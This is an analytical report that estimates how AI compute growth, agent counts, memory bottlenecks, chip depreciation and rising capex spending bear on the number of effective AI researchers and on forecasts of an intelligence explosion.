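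The argument works only if extra copies are valuable. If another million copies would add almost nothing, a company would choose longer thought even if it added only slightly more. Companies' preference for longer thought shows that it adds more than copying does, but not that either option increases research effort by 25x.

*TasteVal* (2026) directly measured how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, and Claude Opus 5.0's choices improved as it used more tokens. Going from its maximum effort setting to a more elaborate setup made its research 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. With λ at 3/4, 53% more researchers would also speed up progress by about 38%. The two numbers measure different things, but comparing them gives no sign that longer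 thought is a worse use of compute than running more copies.

### Do a million copies make a million researchers?

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, and acknowledge room for disagreement. One objection is that researchers may duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this "stepping-on-toes" effect in a model of AI research, where λ is the exponent on the number of researchers. With λ at 3/4, a million researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast as one researcher, and with λ at 1/2 only 1,000 times as fast.

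Human researchers duplicate each other's work, and the growth rates that research effort has to reach already allow for this. Duplication is therefore not a reason to count a million copies of a model as 32,000 researchers. It would justify a discount only if copies duplicated each other's work more than people do. They might, because they share the same training and may all pursue the same ideas. But they may also share what they learn and divide up the work more easily than people do, so λ could be higher or lower for AI than for people.

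Experiments are a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu treat AI research effort as a combination of thinking and compute for experiments. The benefit of extra thinking depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and additional AI researchers have to wait for experimental results.

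Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, but they don't by themselves provide more chips for experiments. If research needs copies and experiments in fixed proportions, and compute grows 2.5x a year, AI research effort would also grow 2.5x a year, even if the number of copies grew 25x. It could grow faster only if better algorithms also made experiments need less compute, or if researchers learned to get the same information from smaller experiments. In fields that need laboratories or clinical trials, the supply of equipment and patients could limit growth to well below 2.5x.

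Tasks that AI can't do set another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI research as a continuous range of tasks, of which AI can do some but never all. Suppose human researchers spend half their time on tasks that AI can take over. Once AI does these tasks at almost no cost, people can spend all their time on the remaining tasks, and research output doubles. Running a thousand times as many copies of the AI would not raise output further. Only a more capable model that can do some of the remaining tasks would raise it.

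*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives "taste", a sense of which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing, as an example of what AI may lack. If people still have to supply it, the value of extra inference compute falls as the number of AI agents grows relative to the number of people directing them.

### How many agents today's chips could run

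The most detailed estimate of the number of AI agents is Epoch AI's from October 2026, which Li and Bye summarise. It starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because this supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce. Multiplying that number by how many agents each chip can run at once gives the total number of agents.

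The result is 30 to 170 million agents for frontier models. A week has 168 hours, about 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so agents running nonstop would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

This projection is for the end of 2027 at the earliest, since data centre construction delays could postpone the use of some chips. A rough estimate for the end of 2026 assumes that shipments grow 2.5x a year, as additions to computing capacity have since 2024, so a little over a third of the three-year total ships in 2025 and 2026. Those chips could run about 10 to 60 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as 50 to 260 million people. These numbers would be higher if memory shipments are growing more slowly than computing capacity. They would be much lower in practice, because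 the calculation leaves no chips for training or experiments.

Counting agents measures how many hours of work they do, but not how good the work is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. InnovationEval, another Epoch AI test, tests whether frontier models can automate AI research and development, and Stewart summarizes the result as "not yet".

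However, the share of research that models can do is rising quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They calculate that a single leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers if AI reached expert level in AI research and needed no more compute to run than today's systems.

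To convert agents into effective researchers, we also need to know the share of agents doing research and the value of an agent's hour compared with a human researcher's. Nobody has measured either well. If 1% of the capacity at the end of 2026 went to research, and an agent's hour were worth between 4% and 20% of a researcher's, the total would be about 100,000 effective researchers, or 1% of the world's ten million human researchers. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, but 1% of the human total is a reasonable starting point.

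### When AI begins to move the total

Suppose that AI can replace people in all research tasks, and that AI research effort starts at 1% of human effort and triples every year while human effort grows 4% a year. The ratio of AI to human effort then grows by a factor of about 2.9 (3 ÷ 1.04) each year. It has to rise 100-fold to reach parity, which takes a little over four years.

| Year | Human researchers (millions) | Effective AI researchers (millions) | AI share of the total | Growth of total effort over the next year |
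|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 8% | 19% |
| 3 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 19% | 42% |
| 4 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 41% | 84% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 24.3 | 67% | 135% |

The growth rate of total research effort is the average of the growth rates of AI and human effort, weighted by each one's share of the total. At the start, AI effort is 1% of the total and grows by 200% a year, while human effort is 99% and grows by 4%, so the total grows by about 6% a year. When each supplies half the effort, the total grows by about 100% a year.

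Under the same weighting, if human effort stopped growing, AI effort would have to grow sixfold in a year to raise total effort by 5% if it made up 1% of the total. It would have to grow 1.5x if it made up 10%, 1.1x if it made up half, and about 1.05x if it made up nearly all. If more compute alone made AI effort grow 2.5x a year, AI could supply the whole 5% once it made up a little over 3% of total effort, and could double total effort in a year once it made up two-thirds.

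## How fast is the world's stock of AI chips growing?

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has more than tripled each year, on average, since 2022. The amount that manufacturers add each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5x a year, and the total's growth is slowing towards that rate. Epoch AI estimates both figures because no company or government publishes a full count of AI chips.

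### Estimating chips from revenue

According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI builds its database of chip sales from financial reports, company disclosures and other evidence. The basic method is to divide a company's revenue from a chip by the chip's estimated price, then convert the result into H100-equivalents. For example, if a company earns $30 billion in a quarter from a chip that is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and has an estimated price of $40,000, the sales estimate is 750,000 chips, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the true price was $50,000, the company sold only 600,000 chips, and the estimate is 25% too high.

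Google keeps most of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its own data centres, so its sales are a poor guide to how many it has. Epoch AI instead looks at Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The average chip was also about 20% faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

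The database covers the major chip designers, so it misses smaller ones. It also counts sales, and a chip may not start running until months after it is sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But sellers may record revenue before a cloud company receives the chips. Cumulative sales also include chips that owners have since retired.

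Epoch AI publishes a median and a range for its sales estimates. Its estimates of who uses the chips show how wide such ranges can be. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, the median is 1.58 million, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. That interval is wide because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else.

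Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's figure from the electrical power of the company's data centres. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 give the figure some independent support. For a fleet averaging about a million H100-equivalents, that spending works out to roughly $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is a plausible rental price.

A constant error in the price doesn't affect growth rates, but missing a price change does. If prices rose 20% and the estimates didn't include the increase, growth of 2.1x would look like 2.5x. Such an error may soon matter, because rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its 2028 financial year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

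### Why the published growth rates differ

MacAskill and Moorhouse used the oldest of the commonly cited figures, growth of 2.3x a year since 2019. Epoch AI estimated it in early 2025, when Hopper-generation chips such as the H100 made up 77% of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. The figure covers only Nvidia and averages the boom after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with three slower years before it.

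The later figure of 3.3x a year covers all major designers and starts in 2022, just before the boom. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It later estimated 20 million for the end of 2025. The two figures are compatible, because companies had sold about 16 million by the end of September and had probably not yet reported their last quarter's sales when Epoch AI made the January estimate. The number of chips was also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since many were slower than an H100 and many were faster. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, of the newer Blackwell generation, were about a sixth of all chips but supplied roughly 40% of the computing power.

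The newest figure, from Josh You in October 2026, is that additions to the stock have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that additions grew roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The stock can grow faster than additions to it for a while, but not indefinitely. After the surge of 2023, additions were very large compared with the existing stock, so the stock grew quickly. As recent additions come to make up nearly all of the stock, its growth rate falls towards the growth rate of additions.

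Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The figures for earlier years are approximate, calculated from these estimates by working backwards from 20 million. The figures for later years assume that additions keep growing 2.5x a year.

| Year | Additions (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold by end of year (million) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
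| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9x |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026, projected | 33 | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027, projected | 83 | 137 | 2.6x |
| 2028, projected | 208 | 345 | 2.5x |

Li measured 2.6x growth in 8-bit compute over the most recent year, which fits this pattern. Extending the 3.3x average from the end of 2025 would give 720 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about twice as many as the table shows. The growth of additions is therefore the better guide to the next few years.

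The growth of additions to the stock could be slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of this since 2024, but Stewart reports that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

Growth in the following quarter suggests the slowdown was temporary. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion, Shilov reports, including $20 billion from Vera Rubin, the systems that contain the new chips. Quarterly revenue was $57 billion a year earlier. If a dollar bought about 30% more computing power than a year before, the historical rate, Nvidia's sales of computing power grew about 2.6x. This estimate is rough because the revenue includes networking equipment and gaming chips, and one strong quarter can't establish a trend.

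### Why arithmetic speed is a poor measure of inference

H100-equivalents leave out memory and communication, which often limit how fast a chip can run a model. Memory can limit speed because the chip has to read the model from it over and over.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The model can process the input all at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the output one token at a time, and for each token the chips read all the parameters, 500 gigabytes of data, from memory. They also read a stored record of each conversation, called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

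The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and doing so for 1,000 tokens takes 0.87 seconds. Each reading can serve many conversations at once. With 100 conversations, all the reading takes about 0.92 seconds and all the arithmetic takes 0.15 seconds. The two can overlap, so the rack finishes in about 0.92 seconds, and its arithmetic units are idle for more than 80% of that time. Doubling memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read data, would therefore double the output, while doubling the speed of the arithmetic units would not increase it. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 conversations.

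In real systems, chips fall further short of their rated memory bandwidth than of their rated arithmetic speed. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related version of Kimi, and the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The memory figure also accounts for the time that chips spend sending data to each other.

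Agents add to the strain because their conversations are long and they repeatedly return to the same text. The KV caches of long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware. Operators then have to move some of the data to slower memory, or between chips, without delaying the work.

Li built the Inference Performance Index to account for these limits. Among Blackwell racks, a GB300 has 54% more memory than a GB200 and does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster. Both improvements can help it run more agents, but neither raises its H100-equivalents, which count only 8-bit operations.

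### Can inference capacity keep outpacing compute?

Agent capacity, which Li measured with the index, grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. Each unit of compute in the stock could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

New chips must have improved by more than the average, because the average also includes old chips. If the stock at the start of the year counts as one unit of compute with one unit of agent capacity, the world added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agent capacity over the year. If few chips retired, each added unit of compute could run about 2.25 times as many agents as the average unit already in service.

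Agent capacity would keep growing faster than compute for a while even if chip design stopped improving, because new chips would make up a growing share of the stock. If additions grew 2.5x a year with no further improvement in agents per unit of compute, agent capacity would grow 3.0x in the next year and 2.7x in the year after, while compute would grow about 2.5x in both. After that, the two would grow at nearly the same rate. A gap as large as this year's would recur only if each new generation again improved memory and communication much faster than 8-bit arithmetic.

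For most of the history of AI hardware, memory improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older report, found that chips' memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years (about 1.2x a year), while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years (about 1.35x a year). If that pattern returned, H100-equivalents would overstate the growth of inference capacity.

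The early evidence on Rubin is mixed. Kampman (2026) reports in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* that Nvidia designed it to improve inference at every level, from the single chip to the rack. But Amir (2026) reports in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia lowered its targets for memory and interconnect bandwidth in October. Chips that missed the original targets could still be a large improvement on Blackwell.

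Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1x a year and its compute 3.4x. Workloads limited by memory bandwidth can grow at the faster rate for a time, but if memory bandwidth keeps growing faster than compute, compute eventually becomes the bottleneck. When Epoch AI simulated requests of different lengths, inference capacity grew close to 3.4x a year for all of them. So if compute growth settles at 2.5x a year, inference capacity for a fixed model should eventually grow at about that rate too.

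The 4.6x figure is therefore probably about right for the past year but too high for the next five. Growth is more likely to be perhaps 3x for a year or two and then fall to about 2.5x, unless chip designers find another improvement of the same size.

### Why the leading developers grow faster

OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5x in 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI went from using the equivalent of about 6% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2024 to about 9% a year later. Anthropic's compute may be growing even faster. Its spending on compute has been increasing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

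Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the world's AI compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and about half if only 12 million were. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, open models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta, for example, owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, but third parties estimated that only about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025.

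AI developers can't grow for long by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. At the same rates, the five leading developers, which together start with 38%, would use all the world's compute after a little over three years. They could then grow only as fast as the total.

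This limits how much research effort can be added by shifting chips towards the best models. If AI researchers run only on frontier models, moving all the world's AI compute to the five leading developers would give those researchers a one-time increase in chips of about 2.6x. Additions of new chips now grow by nearly that factor every year. Projecting the world's research effort from a frontier developer's 4x growth is therefore misleading.

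### What growing demand implies

Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the stock of chips that produces it. According to Epoch AI, Google's token traffic and the estimated total across all providers have both grown about 10x a year, compared with 3.4x for inference capacity at a fixed model size.

Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, but only 500 million if each had 128,000 input tokens. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple can, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but might not if they were long, as agents' requests typically are.

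Token counts measure demand imperfectly because they mix tokens from small, cheap models with tokens from large ones. But prices and quotas also suggest that chips are scarce. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak times.

Buyers want more chips than they can get, so a lack of customers is unlikely to slow additions to the stock soon, provided that customers can keep paying. But research has to compete with other uses of AI for those chips. While chips are scarce, it is optimistic to assume that research will keep a constant share of them, unless research is worth more to its buyers than software engineering or customer service is to theirs.

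### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25x a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Worked backward from its end point, the forecast implies about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by then. The forecast implies 44 million at the end of 2026, while the total would be 53 million if additions kept growing 2.5x a year. At that rate, the total would reach 137 million by the end of 2027, well above the forecast. Even if additions only doubled each year in 2026 and 2027, total sales would reach 100 million.

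The forecast is harder to meet if only chips in operation count. The running stock has to grow 2.5x a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2027 if it was 16 million at the end of 2025, and 2.9x a year if it was 12 million. If additions stay on trend, about 108 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2027 with a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, and about 86 million with a two-quarter delay. So far, the forecast looks about right for chips in operation and somewhat too low for chips sold.

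## How do chip failure, ageing and replacement affect the number of AI researchers?

Some chips in the compute stock break, and owners switch others off because a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract these losses from its totals, because they are probably small while sales are growing so fast. They matter more when the stock grows more slowly.

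### The stock equation

Let *K* be the compute stock, *N* the computing power that buyers add per year, and δ (delta) the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock lost each year. Then

change in *K* per year = *N* − δ*K*

Dividing both sides by *K* gives the stock's growth rate:

growth rate of *K* = *N*/*K* − δ

If the stock grows at a constant rate *g*, then *N*/*K* must be constant too, so purchases must also grow at *g*. Rearranging gives

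*K* = *N*/(*g* + δ)

Here *g* is a continuously compounded rate, so growth of 2.5x a year means a *g* of 0.92. If the stock is smaller than this formula implies, *N*/*K* is larger and the stock grows faster than *g* until it catches up. If the stock is larger than the formula implies, it grows more slowly than *g*. In the long run, the stock therefore grows as fast as purchases, whatever the value of δ. Chips that last three years and chips that last ten give the same long-run growth in the number of AI researchers, but the longer-lasting chips support more researchers at any given time.

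Of the *N* units bought each year, δ*K* replace losses, which is a fraction δ/(*g* + δ) of purchases. The stock is smaller by the same fraction than it would be if chips lasted forever. With δ at 20% and growth of 2.5x a year, the stock is 18% smaller, and growth makes up the difference in less than three months. With growth of 3% a year, it is 87% smaller, and making up the difference would take about 69 years.

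The equation assumes that old and new chips leave service at the same rate. The last column of the next table shows the opposite extreme, where every chip works for exactly five years and then stops. The other columns correspond to average lives of ten, five and three years.

| Growth of the stock | Replacement share of purchases, δ = 10% | δ = 20% | δ = 33% | Every chip lasts exactly five years |
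|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 10% | 18% | 27% | 1% |
| 1.4x a year | 23% | 37% | 50% | 19% |
| 1.03x a year | 77% | 87% | 92% | 86% |

In a boom, the two assumptions lead to very different results. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the chips now leaving service were bought five years ago, when purchases were about a hundredth of today's. At 3% growth, the results are nearly the same, because purchases five years ago were nearly as large as today's. The middle row is roughly what would happen if buyers' spending grew 3% a year and each dollar bought 35% more computing power every year.

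### How often do chips fail?

Large clusters break down often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters. If none of the failed hardware returned to service, IBM would lose between a fifth and nearly half of the hardware in those clusters in a year.

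Most failures are temporary, though. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 of Meta's interruptions. This is about nine a year for every hundred chips, which people often cite as a 9% failure rate. But Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies Delta, a University of Illinois cluster with 608 H100s and 448 A100s, the previous generation of chip. Each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as an A100, possibly because it has more memory. However, recovery mechanisms, such as replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare, handled 92% of these errors on the H100s.

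Operators replaced only six of Delta's chips, according to Zeoli, a yearly rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Delta's chips were also in use only about half the time, and busier chips might wear out faster. A much larger sample suggests that heavy use isn't a great problem, though the data cover only one kind of fault. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100 chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip cannot correct.

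Failures also cause downtime, even when the chip survives. One memory error on Delta put a machine out of service for 19 hours. On average, the machines were available more than 99% of the time, but Cui and colleagues calculated that an operator would need 5% spare capacity to keep a large job running 99.9% of the time. This reduces the number of AI researchers by a few per cent, but the loss doesn't build up from year to year as depreciation does.

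Training suffers more from interruptions than inference does. The chips in a training run work in step, so a single failure can stop them all. *ReviveMoE* cites an early case in which Meta spent 56% of the training time for its OPT-175B model dealing with failures. A chip that fails during inference stops only the AI researchers running on its group of chips.

Physical failure alone therefore gives a δ of about 1%, or a few per cent at most.

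### When do owners retire chips that still work?

Zeoli lists several chips that cloud companies retired after about seven to nine years, though none had stopped working. Google closed its last service using Nvidia's P100 in September 2026, about nine years after it began offering the chip to customers. Microsoft retired the V100 at eight years, and both companies retired the older K80 at about seven. Zeoli traces the common claim that busy AI chips last only one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

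These dates mark the end of each service, so the companies may have removed many of the chips earlier. Manufacturer support also affects how long chips stay in use. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the new version of its CUDA programming software in August 2025, also after eight years.

An owner with power and space to spare should keep a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Amazon rented out A100s for $4.10 an hour in 2020. In 2026 they rent for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40 an hour, including power and data-centre space. If rents kept falling at the same rate, they would take about six more years to reach that cost. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

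A six-year-old A100 does as many operations per second as it did when it was new, so it can run just as many copies of the same model. The 18% yearly fall in its rent doesn't mean that δ is 18%, because δ in the stock equation counts only computing power that leaves service.

Rents also depend on how scarce chips are. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, before rising to $2.35 by March 2026. LeMagIT's *Oracle arrive à revendre des capacités de GPU vieilles de 4 ans* (2026) reports that Oracle has resold four-year-old chip capacity for 20% more than its original price, and attributes Oracle's pricing power to a shortage of computing capacity. High rents show that old chips still do work worth paying for, but owners might retire them sooner if new chips became easy to get.

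If all chips lasted seven to nine years, δ at slow growth would be about 11% to 14%. A δ of 20%, or an average life of five years, is therefore a fairly cautious assumption. It is still plausible, because owners are more likely to retire chips early when power is scarce and new chips are much more efficient. Very few chips are old enough to retire yet, so current losses are probably closer to the failure rate than to 20%. If the stock has grown 2.5x a year for long enough, chips more than seven years old make up less than 0.2% of all the computing power ever sold.

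### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the number of years they expect to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Choosing the longer life raises reported profits in the early years but doesn't change how many chips are running.

Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to theCUBE Research. Other cloud companies also lengthened theirs, and lives of five or six years became common. In 2025, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological development, particularly in AI. But at about the same time, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers and networking equipment to five and a half years. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends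 Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft lengthened its data centre lifespans in July 2026.

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that large technology companies depreciate their chips over far too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. The National Law Review explains that this estimate assumes companies replace their hardware every two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have found that the chips last that long.

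Analysts at Alpine Macro also think the fears are exaggerated, partly because of software advances, according to Fortune (2025). Rajgopal cites a similar argument from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) argues that differences in accounting lives aren't evidence of dishonesty. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years can reasonably choose a shorter life than one that plans to use them for six. The company that sells should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which makes the difference in yearly depreciation smaller. Companies also have a reason not to choose lives that are too long, because they have to report a loss if they retire equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million in such charges when it shortened its accounting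 lives.

Brightman, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026), makes a stronger argument that chips lose their economic value quickly. Brightman considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying, running and financing it, and argues that by this test AI chips last much less than the five or six years used in company accounts.

But this mainly tests whether a chip was worth buying. Switching it off later doesn't recover the money spent on it. Zeoli estimates that an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years. At a constant rent of $1.70 an hour, the low point of October 2025, it would have earned only about $8,000 a year and taken five years to repay its cost. Its owner might have regretted buying it but would still have kept it running, because the rent was more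 than four times the running cost.

If Burry were right about how soon chips leave service, there would be fewer AI researchers. An average life of three years instead of six would reduce the stock of chips by about 13% if the stock grew 2.5x a year, and by about 46% if it grew 3% a year. The evidence on failures and rents gives little support for a life that short.

Accounting could still affect the number of AI researchers by changing how many new chips companies buy. If companies assumed shorter chip lives in their accounts, their reported profits would fall, and investors might be less willing to fund more chips. Lenders are already more cautious than the companies are in their accounts. According to Zeoli, they require borrowers to repay loans secured by AI chips within three to five years.

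Accounting depreciation also doesn't measure how much companies must spend to keep their stock of computing power from shrinking, because it is based on the chips' original price. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, replacing the computing power of a five-year-old chip costs only about 27% of the chip's original price.

### Replacing chips where power is fixed

An owner who can't get more electricity can still add computing power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that each H100 in a data centre uses 1,453 watts, including its share of the power for other computing equipment. A GB200 uses 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. The next table compares two ways of using 100 megawatts of computing equipment.

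| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 68,800 | 47,800 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 68,800 | 121,000 |

Replacing every H100 with GB200s multiplies the site's computing power by 1.76, even though the site then has 30% fewer chips. The number of AI researchers could rise by more than that, because chips have improved faster at running agents than at 8-bit arithmetic.

Replacing old chips is an expensive way to add computing power. The owner buys 121,000 H100-equivalents but gains only 52,000, because the other 69,000 make up for the old chips removed. At a new site with its own power supply, the same purchase would add all 121,000. Replacement therefore makes most sense where new power would take years to arrive or cost too much.

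Even then, Rajgopal notes that the new chips may need new power and cooling equipment, or even a new building. The old H100s may also remain useful elsewhere. If the owner sells them to someone with spare power, they remain part of the world's compute stock.

Owners are more likely to replace chips gradually. If the owner switched another fifth of the site's power to GB200s each year, computing power would grow by 15% in the first year and reach 1.76x its original level after five years, an average of 12% a year. Growth would then stop unless even more efficient chips were available.

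If the efficiency of new chips keeps improving at a continuous rate *h* and a site's electricity supply is constant, its computing power also grows at *h* in the long run. How often the owner replaces chips affects the amount of computing power but not its long-run growth rate. If the owner replaces a fraction δ of the site's capacity each year, measured by electricity use, the site has δ/(*h* + δ) of the computing power it would have if every chip were new. When efficiency improves 1.3x a year, replacing 20% of capacity a year gives the site 43% of that maximum, while replacing a third gives it 56%. Faster replacement therefore increases the number of AI researchers if the electricity supply is fixed and the owner can afford the extra chips, but retiring chips sooner reduces the number if the budget for chips is fixed.

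## How long can spending on AI compute outgrow the economy?

About two-thirds of the recent growth in AI compute additions has come from higher spending. Additions have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If each dollar bought 1.35x as much computing power each year as the year before, spending must have grown about 1.85x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.35). These factors multiply, but we can add them if we express them as doublings. Additions doubled about 1.3 times a year, with 0.9 of a doubling from higher spending and 0.4 from more computing power per dollar.

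Spending on AI compute that grows 1.85x a year takes up a larger share of the economy every year, whereas better hardware increases compute without taking anything from the rest of the economy.

### How much companies spend now

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. They record it as capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

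That is close to the 1.85x calculated from compute additions, but the two figures measure different things. Capex includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and many AI chips go to other buyers. SemiAnalysis puts worldwide spending on AI chips (accelerators) at $392 billion in 2026, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026). Capex is much larger partly because data centres also need buildings, power equipment and networks.

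Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The AI boom had doubled that share from 0.7%.

### When would the share hit a ceiling?

If spending grows 50% a year and the economy grows 5% a year, including inflation, spending's share of the economy grows by a factor of 1.43 (1.5 ÷ 1.05) each year. Starting from 1.4%, the share would reach 5% after about three and a half years, in the second half of 2029, and 10% after about five and a half, in 2031. The next table gives results for other growth rates. Its last column shows how fast compute additions would grow if each dollar bought 1.35x as much computing power as the year before.

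| Yearly growth of spending | Years until 5% of GDP | Years until 10% of GDP | Growth of compute additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.4x a year |
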